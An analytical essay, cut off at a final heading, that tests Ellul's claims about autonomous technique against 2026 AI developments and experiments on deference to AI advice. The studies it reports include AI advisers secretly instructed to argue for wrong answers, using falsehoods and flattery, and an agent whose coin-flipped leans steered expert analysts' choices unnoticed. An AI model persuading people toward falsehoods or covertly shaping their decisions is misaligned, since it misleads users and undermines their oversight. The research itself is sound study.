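Heystee applies Ellul's argument to the people who warn about advanced AI, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group. They fear that an AI system might one day escape human control. Heystee thinks they are wrong to look for a particular machine, to assume that people can still direct how AI develops, and above all to place the danger in the future. Heystee does not dismiss their scenario and is willing to trust specialists on how likely it is. A "rogue" AI would oppose people openly, but Heystee counts technology as "out of control" if it runs counter to human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them.

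The first half of that definition is hard to apply. Heystee says technology is not rogue, since it mostly does not frustrate anyone, because schools and workplaces teach people to want what it offers. But if people want what they get, technology runs counter to their purposes only if it has pushed aside other, truer purposes. Heystee believes it has, since the values people now hold are not freely chosen, but gives no way to find out what they would have wanted otherwise. Winner's examples are easier to test, because we can check whether a school stopped valuing writing after the new tests came in.

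The second half of the claim, that there is no obvious way back, is hard to refute for another reason. In a footnote, Heystee repeats Ellul's proviso that people might still change society's direction in some unforeseeable way. An unforeseeable way back is by definition not an obvious one, so the proviso can't count against the claim.

Heystee does, however, make testable predictions that calls for a pause will have no effect on the forces driving AI development, and that people's power to limit or direct it will be "marginal at best". The record so far mostly supports the prediction about pauses. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and the leading ones carried on. Heystee's paper appeared that same year, so this hardly counts as a successful forecast.

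A better test came in December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause the research and to put any further work through a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Heystee was right about the pause, but the companies did limit something, and whether the limit is marginal depends on what an attacker could have done with the findings.

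The same month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. Her reason was that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, rivalry limits what any one laboratory or government can achieve by stopping.

### The race in 2026

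Much of what AI companies did in 2026 looks like what Ellul would have expected. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, so rivalry also limited what the public could learn about how fast AI was advancing.

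An AI system that helps to build its successor is close to a literal case of self-augmentation, though people are still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. But how much of the work people do doesn't determine whether they could stop it. A company might automate all of its research and still have directors who can halt it with one vote, while another whose staff write every line by hand might not dare to stop for fear of its competitors.

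Governments feel the same pressure. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told EU leaders in November that Europe planned seven large computing centres for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua. Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe risked falling further behind, EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*. In China, Alibaba launched a new flagship model and claimed that it rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg called this a "riposte" in its headline.

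Whether laboratories in a race have any choice depends on the stakes. The following invented numbers show how good each outcome is for one laboratory when it and a rival can each hold back or press on.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **This laboratory holds back** | 3 | 1 |
| **This laboratory presses on** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever its rival does, each laboratory scores one point more by pressing on. Both therefore press on and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Neither can reach that outcome alone, and a promise would not help much, since each gains by breaking it. They need an enforceable agreement. Ellul's argument depends on this kind of situation, and even here the laboratories are stuck with the worse outcome only if they act separately.

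Now suppose that racing ahead alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers and regulators distrust the winner. Racing is still the best response to a rival who races, but holding back is now the best response to one who holds back. Each laboratory's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so trustworthy information about the rival may be enough to persuade both to hold back. Both laboratories may race in either situation, so the two can look identical from outside.

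On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a way to keep AI's advance subject to human choice. Laboratories would agree on limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more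 reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and reward.

If the spread of technique were beyond human choice, we would not expect two rivals to compare figures and discuss a shared limit. But nobody has agreed to a limit yet, and neither company has given anything up. Kaplan's objection is also close to Winner's. If the laboratories define a dangerous model by one number, their engineers will have a reason to build models that score as safe on that measure but are powerful in other ways.

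### A company that accepted a lower score

The Chinese company Moonshot did give up some capability to limit misuse. Before releasing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the company gave up about a sixth of its gain.

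This counts against automatism as Ellul stated it. Moonshot's staff knew that one method gave a higher score, but chose another for a reason the score didn't capture. A defender of Ellul could say that they were maximising something else, such as safety or the goodwill of regulators, but that would again make automatism true by definition.

The case is weaker as evidence about rivalry, because Moonshot sacrificed little. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* shows the model leading its class in early December on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so no competitor had overtaken it. And because anybody can download and modify an open-weight model, someone who wants the missing skills may be able to train them back in.

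### Why three businesses in four have not adopted AI

AI use at work is rising gradually, though it ought to spread quickly wherever AI helps if efficiency alone decides adoption. Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% use it daily.

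Ellul could easily explain the difference in AI adoption between industries. A roofing firm may have compared the methods and found, correctly, that AI would not help it much. Low adoption refutes him only where AI would clearly do the job better and people still decline it. These surveys do not show how often that happens.

The firms that have adopted AI may be the harder case for Ellul. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI would seem obviously the best method to a manager who counts lines of code,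 but might not seem worth adopting to one who counts customers. Companies that adopt it without a measurable benefit are not acting on a calculation. They may be investing for the future or following everyone else, and following everyone else would fit Ellul's later idea of the bluff much better than his earlier idea of automatism.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), give the more usual explanation. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutions reformed, which assumes that people can reform them.

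The delay fits Ellul's account. In *The Technological System* he wrote that an administration would have to change its whole structure to use computers properly, and that people often preferred the simplest uses because the rest was so difficult. He also counted methods of organisation as techniques, so for him, when a firm is slow to reorganise, one technique is lagging behind another. His real disagreement with Kapoor and his colleagues is therefore over whether institutions can influence what AI is used for while they adapt to it. Ellul thought they could only adapt.

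### Technologies that people refused

Some refusals have lasted longer. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, but in November 1978 its citizens voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch it on. Parliament then banned nuclear power. Several neighbouring countries ran reactors for decades, while Austria stayed rich and non-nuclear. This is almost exactly the kind of case that would count against the claim that refusals do not last, because a modern state surrounded by competitors rejected an effective technique it had already paid for and has kept to that decision for 48 years.

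A defender of Ellul would point out that Austria has plenty of hydroelectric power and imports electricity, some of it from nuclear stations abroad, so Austrians refused one technique and relied on others. That is fair, and it suggests a more accurate version of Ellul's claim, in which refusals last when there is a substitute whose drawbacks people can bear. On this version, technique no longer escapes human choice, but people give something up when they refuse it. How much they would give up by refusing AI for any given task remains an open question.

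In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land because of the noise. Winner thought people had come to admire values such as speed for their own sake, yet this refusal lasted half a century, until June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban.

Biological weapons come closer to an arms race. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty against such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built up a huge programme. The United States did not go back to making the weapons, but it did not know the full extent of the Soviet effort, and it had nuclear weapons to fall back on. The case shows that a state can renounce an effective weapon, but we don't know whether the United States would have kept to its decision if it had known how large the Soviet programme was.

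### Observations that would decide the matter

To test Ellul's claim about rivalry among businesses, a study would need to pair firms that adopt AI with similar firms in the same trade that don't, follow them for perhaps ten years, and record why any holdouts change their minds. Ellul is right if the holdouts lose customers until they close or adopt AI, and wrong if they do as well as the adopters and still refuse it.

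An agreed limit on laboratories will offer little evidence about Ellul's claim until a company has reason to exceed it. If a company reached the limit, saw a competitor pass it, and still held to it for several years while losing a significant number of customers, that would be strong evidence against Ellul. It would be strong evidence for him if every company abandoned its limit as soon as the first rival broke it, although a later agreement with inspections and penalties might still succeed where a voluntary one had failed.

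Testing for reverse adaptation requires records from before the technology arrived. A hospital could write down now what it expects of its doctors, including things no program scores, such as taking time with a frightened patient. After five years with AI, it could check which of those aims still affect promotions and budgets, and whether anyone had decided to drop the others.

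## Do people follow a computer's advice when it is wrong?

Ellul expected people to accept a computer's results whatever happened, but said little about why. Norbert Wiener, Günther Anders, Joseph Weizenbaum and Neil Postman each suggested a reason. Their reasons differ enough that experiments that give people faulty advice can support some and count against others.

### Why the critics expected people to believe machines

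In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener described the "gadget worshiper", an engineer or manager who admires machines because they are fast and accurate and never talk back. He suspected that such people also want to avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions, though he admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case. A machine they don't fully understand is convenient to blame for the outcome because it has "a presumed objectivity". Wiener compared this with castaways who draw lots to decide which of them to eat first, and with putting some blank cartridges among the live ones for a firing squad.

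Wiener also thought gadget worshipers were mistaken about what they would get, because a machine pursues literally whatever goal people set it. He compared this to a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple use a magic monkey's paw to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. People who hand a task to a machine therefore have to think harder beforehand about what they want. Wiener wrote that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock", in a passage that the literary website The Marginalian (2019) reprints.

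Anders attributed this deference to what he called Promethean shame, after Prometheus, the Titan who in Greek myth made human beings and stole fire for them. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, an essay on his 1956 book, explains that people can feel this shame even when alone, and that it includes a wish to be like a machine, whose parts a mechanic can repair or replace. Anders also shared some of Wiener's suspicion. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes his description of computing machines that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility".

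Anders's most striking example comes from the Korean War. As he told it, the American government took strategic decisions away from General Douglas MacArthur and gave them to an "electronic brain", which could weigh only the data people could feed it. The essay in Political Theology Network repeats the story but offers no evidence for it. In the usual historical account, President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, with the agreement of his senior military advisers, because the general had publicly challenged the policy of keeping the war limited. No computer appears in that account, and very few computers existed at the time. The story helps explain what Anders feared, but it is not reliable evidence that anyone deferred to a computer.

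Weizenbaum had seen people believe in ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in what the user typed and turning the sentence into a question. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought a version of it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that even short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is an anecdote about a few people, and they were confiding in ELIZA, which gave no advice.

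Weizenbaum's argument about large programs is closer to the experiments. Teams write and patch such programs over many years. Once the original programmers have left, nobody can explain how the whole program arrives at its results, and the officials who rely on it cannot tell when they should stop. One of his examples was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Pentagon computers turned true reports of the raids into false ones, as their operators intended, and Weizenbaum thought senior officials believed the false reports because they came from a computer. But the officials might well have believed the same reports from a trusted colonel.

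Postman's *Technopoly* (1992) borrows the term "agentic shift" from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose subjects gave what they thought were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The term describes people moving responsibility for an outcome from themselves to a more abstract agent. Postman saw this whenever a clerk said that the computer had determined something, and he thought the phrase worked much like "It is God's will". The book also suggests that such deference is not limited to computers. Postman liked to invent absurd research findings, credit them to a famous university and tell them to his colleagues, most of whom believed him or at least didn't disbelieve him.

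### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all. In the first, people followed a chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time when they consulted it. The puzzles were the kind that make people think of a wrong answer first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

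In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot if they wished. Those working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it.

The fall in correct answers from about 46% to 31.5% measures the harm better than the 80% agreement rate does, because some people would probably have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. People consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If its presence made no difference to the other puzzles, those consultations account for the whole fall of 14.3 points. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives about 27, so roughly 27 of every 100 consultations that produced wrong advice led someone to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right.

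People with the chatbot scored about 51% on average across right and wrong advice, slightly better than people without it. Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, it did not lower scores overall, probably because people tend to make the same mistakes without it.

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This is a problem for Anders, because people who feel ashamed beside a superior machine should become less sure of themselves. But participants rated their confidence in their answers rather than in their abilities, and someone might be sure of an answer because they think the machine is cleverer than they are.

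The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 72% of its wrong answers and 67% of its right ones, compared with 75% and 80% for people with unlimited time. The people under time pressure therefore showed no sign of being able to tell right advice from wrong, though some had probably just run out of time.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other half, and followed slightly more of its right ones, 92% against 88%. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because people who had only grown more suspicious would have rejected more right answers too. But they still accepted more than half the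 wrong answers, even though they could see that the chatbot was often wrong. Since they received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which of them helped.

Trying harder did not protect people from bad advice either. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and those with money and feedback scored 64% on it, against 42% for the others. On puzzles where wrong advice was available, the scores were 45.5% and 31%. Wrong advice therefore lowered the motivated group's score by about 19 points and the other group's by about 12. One puzzle per person is a weak baseline, so that difference may not mean much. But it looks as if motivated people reasoned better on their own and then lost much of the benefit by consulting the chatbot.

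Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. People who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to do so. This suggests that much of the deference came from attitudes participants already held, which matters when judging whether their behaviour was reasonable.

### Four errors in a row

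Shaw and Nave's chatbot mixed right and wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people would stop listening to an assistant that was never right. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability. One was which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size. Students in the first two experiments got about half right, no better than guessing.

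Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" in text conversations of up to five minutes. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. The researchers warned students that it might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student changed sides. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

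The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Students | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident of their answer, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident of their answer, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

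The confident students had answered the fifth question correctly, so everyone in the bottom two rows who changed sides abandoned a correct answer. The always-wrong assistant's apparent advantage over the always-right one in the last row is small enough to be chance. Students relied less on a bad assistant only if somebody told them it was bad.

The 61% in the top row is the most surprising figure, because those students had seen the assistant fail four times out of four. They were so unsure of their answers that Jones and colleagues expected about 40% of the group as a whole to change sides by chance, but 61% is still significantly more than chance. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other answer, but few students seem to have done this.

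Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the early conversations, about questions they felt sure of, they resisted false claims more than true ones. In the second experiment, they correctly estimated afterwards that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the others. But on the fifth question, they did not act on what they had noticed. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep a particular answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

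Most of these students accepted the assistant's answer in the first conversation. A good record raised their trust only a little, but a bad one could lower it a lot if they found out about it.

### Are people more trusting of AI than of one another?

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the AI advisers with other participants. People sided with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. A record of helpfulness made the AI more persuasive but made no significant difference for the humans.

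These figures reflect more than trust in the adviser. The human advisers had to argue for whichever side they drew, which about half the time was the side they had rejected. Many knew little about the subject. Even when defending the truth, they made a false statement in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI, and one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. A knowledgeable person with time to write might have done as well.

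The experimenters did not tell people whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Nearly everyone who had talked to the AI guessed correctly. Those who had talked to a human were split almost evenly between thinking their adviser was an AI and thinking it was a person. Both groups had received human advice of the same quality, and they changed sides about equally often (51% and 47%, respectively). If people trusted advice more just because it came from a computer, we would expect a larger difference.

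The third experiment supports the same conclusion. Some students got only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. Of these students, 17% adopted that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Postman's clerk, who reports what the computer has determined, would have persuaded few of them, because most needed arguments, which computers in 1992 could not supply.

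Conversation is closer to what worried Weizenbaum about ELIZA. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most clearly linked to successful persuasion, even when they considered only the AI's first message. They did not assign flattery at random, though, so it may not have caused anyone to change sides. Students who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Few of the students had advanced knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

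### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People who doubt both their own answer and the computer's can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to see how often participants would do so. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write about such details, so a language model trained mostly on text is likely to make something up, and the model used in the experiments nearly always did.

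In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above the results in many search engines, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

Among people with no money at stake, those with AI answered more questions but got only 9% right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Besides filling in blanks with the AI's answers, some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, a much larger increase than in Shaw and Nave's study.

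Money helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and gained or lost nothing by declining. When people saw a reminder of this at every question, "I don't know" answers rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. People also asked for advice less often, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they report that it did not.

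Still, the deference was expensive by the experiment's standards. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Under those reminders, people with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of six cents a question. People without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost about half a cent a question.

If people consult machines to escape responsibility for mistakes, as Wiener suggested, a penalty for mistakes should have led more of them to consult the machine, but it led fewer to do so. However, Wiener had in mind officials whom other people might blame. Nobody in these experiments had to explain a decision to a boss or a court, so participants had nothing to gain by blaming the computer.

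The choice of AI matters too. Marcoccia and colleagues used Step 3.5 Flash, which was easy to build into their survey, and did not show participants its name. They also tried their questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right. Someone using one of those models would often have improved their answers by replacing "I don't know" with the AI's answer.

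### Aversion, appreciation and learning

For a long time psychologists worried more about the opposite mistake, ignoring good advice from a formula. In 1954 Paul Meehl collected studies in which simple statistical formulas predicted patients' and students' outcomes at least as well as trained clinicians did, and many clinicians went on ignoring the formulas. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reluctance algorithm aversion. They asked people to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model perform were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

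Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. They gave people identical advice, such as an estimate of a man's weight from a photograph, and told them it came from either an algorithm or other people. People adjusted their own estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. This is the cleanest test of whether people trust computers more than other advisers, and it supports Weizenbaum. Yet most people moved only part of the way towards the algorithm's figure, and the professional forecasters in the study relied on it so little that their accuracy suffered.

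The two findings are compatible if people start with a favourable view of algorithms but lose much of their trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Jones and colleagues' students behaved in roughly this way. If so, a few errors could make people distrust a system that is still better than they are, and the opposite of Weizenbaum's claim would be true for anyone who had seen a good system fail.

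The experiment with one-line messages contains a case of under-reliance, although the paper does not present it as one. For some students, the assistant was right on the first four questions, and feedback confirmed it each time. On two of those questions, it had contradicted an answer the student was very sure of. When it contradicted them again on the fifth question, only 25% followed it. The fifth message was false, so the other 75% gave the right answer. They were lucky, because on the evidence they had, they should probably have trusted the assistant. Students in these experiments were wrong about 45% of the time even when they rated their confidence at 90% or more.

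Many people also make little or no use of the computer. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or not at all. That was reasonable because the chatbot was wrong half the time, but they could not have known this at the start. With a chatbot that solved most such puzzles, they would have missed an easy way to get many more answers right.

Li and Steyvers found that the same participants at first accepted many of the AI's wrong answers and rejected more than a quarter of its right ones. After fifty quick lessons with feedback, both kinds of error fell by well over half. If people had a fixed tendency to defer to computers, we would not expect them to unlearn it in a single session, or to learn to accept more good advice at the same time.

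### Advice that was engineered to be wrong

Three research teams deliberately set up their AI to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave gave the chatbot hidden instructions, Jones and colleagues ordered theirs to argue for false answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions it would get wrong. With a normally reliable AI, they would have collected very few wrong answers and could not have distinguished uncritical acceptance from sensible trust.

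Participants in Shaw and Nave's laboratory did not know that the chatbot had been sabotaged. If a participant had asked chatbots for help with hundreds of problems and found them nearly always right about short puzzles, accepting this one's answer without much thought was a sensible policy that happened to fail. That participant did nothing wrong by the strategy-graded standard, which judges people by what they could expect from an adviser. We can't tell from the first experiment alone whether participants were following such a policy or were gullible.

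Deference is harder to excuse when people get feedback. Participants in the third experiment found out after each puzzle whether they had been right, so anyone who kept consulting the chatbot could see that it was often wrong. They still followed 58% of its wrong answers. Similarly, 61% of unsure students sided with an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. Outside experience might explain some of this, since four questions are few compared with years of using computers, but the effect seems too large for that to be the whole explanation.

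The results without feedback may reflect a lack of information more than an excess of trust. Students who never learned the right answers had little reason to lower their opinion of the assistant. On hard questions, a sensible person whose own guesses are no better than chance may well change their answer after hearing a fluent argument. Jones and colleagues found that assistants with perfect and hopeless records were equally persuasive, but this may mainly show that people can't judge an adviser on a subject they don't understand. That is still worrying in practice.

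Experiments that use deliberate errors also can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people follow 80% of wrong answers, they adopt a mistake in 40 of every 100 consultations when half the answers are wrong, but in only four when 5% are wrong. Real errors may also be easier or harder to spot than artificial ones. An ordinary chatbot that hasn't been instructed to win the argument might admit a mistake when the user objects, but its rare mistakes might concern the things its users know least about.

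The design of the experiments may also explain some of the deference. People who find a chatbot built into a questionnaire may assume that the researchers vouch for it or want them to use it. The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study earned a base payment of 30 pence and had little reason to care whether they got the colour of a cartoon turtle right. Paying them for accuracy reduced their reliance on AI, so some of the deference came from not caring about the answer. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, and say they don't know whether people would be better at judging the assistant if more were at stake.

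### How well Weizenbaum's claim survives

The claim that people trust computers beyond their reliability fails where people get prompt feedback, because they then rely on computers less when the computers get worse. Without feedback they don't adjust in this way, and the claim holds. The claim also implies that people accept bad advice more often than they reject good advice, and this is mostly true. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the wrong answers they saw and rejected very few of the right ones. Even after training, Li and Steyvers's participants accepted bad advice somewhat more readily than they rejected good advice.

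But a person with the same habits can trust a chatbot far too much when it is wrong half the time and too little when it is nearly always right, even on the same day. AI systems have improved a great deal since the models in these experiments came out, so trust that was plainly excessive for the film questions may already be about right for school mathematics.

People lack a way to tell when a computer's advice is wrong, and Weizenbaum was right about the reason. He thought people could not judge a program whose workings nobody could explain. In the experiments, people judged the program quite well from its results but very badly from what it told them. Knowledge of the subject helped, but only up to a point. Jones and colleagues estimate that when people began 90% confident, the AI was 17 points less persuasive arguing for a false answer than for a true one. When they began 50% confident,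 there was almost no difference.

People mostly consult an AI about things they don't know, where they are least able to resist a false answer. How soon they find out varies widely. A programmer who asks for a few lines of code can run them and see an error within seconds. Someone who asks whether to change careers will learn the result years later, after luck and the economy have also affected it, and will never know what would have happened if they had ignored the advice.

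## Do experts who work with AI agents still make the decisions?

Ellul claimed that the person in charge merely registers what the method shows to be best. Puzzles with one right answer are a poor test of this claim, because someone who always accepts the answer of a computer that is usually right may be behaving sensibly. Much professional work has no single right answer. A statistician who has to say whether a farm programme raised productivity must first choose a measure of productivity, and two competent statisticians may choose differently without either making a mistake. No calculation settles that choice, so if experts still make any decisions, they should be making this one.

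Judgment calls of this kind also suit an experiment, because researchers can flip a coin to choose which of two defensible options the computer recommends, and nobody has to give bad advice. People who choose for themselves will agree with the computer about half the time, and any agreement beyond that comes from its influence.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reported a randomised trial built on this idea. The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, and all of them worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the study. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert decides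 what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

The participants were reasonably well qualified. All had passed a test of causal inference, 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to a Chinese news report by 新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). They had to advise the board of a fictional farming cooperative on a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4% and to drop it otherwise, but had not said how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices the analysts had to make to reach an estimate.

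| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

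Together the four decisions allow 16 analyses. Each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, so two sound analyses could easily fall on opposite sides of the board's threshold.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and also whether it favoured expanding or dropping the service. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side but to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants knew or guessed this.

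Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of this agreement was coincidence, since the agent sometimes argued for what they would have chosen anyway. With that coincidence removed, the trial's main estimate is that the agent's lean raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points, so roughly 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the agent had been randomly assigned to favor the other option. In the remaining 28%, participants would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent favored that choice in about half of those cases, which accounts for the other 14 points.

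When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when it agreed. But such disagreements were fairly unusual. The agent stated its view before the participant did on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, as the German technology site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

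The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean there made a difference of 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069), though with 50 people the true effect could be large or close to nothing. The agent also did not clearly persuade people to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate. But in an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance, the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Most analysts seem to have compared their estimate with the board's threshold and recommended whatever followed. That last step is close to the mere registering that Ellul described, but the estimate itself depended largely on the agent's leans, which were decided by coin toss.

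Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They were not necessarily fooling themselves, since people asked to justify a choice normally give reasons without saying where the reasons came from. But their explanations showed almost nothing about how much the agent had contributed.

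### Was it reasonable to go along?

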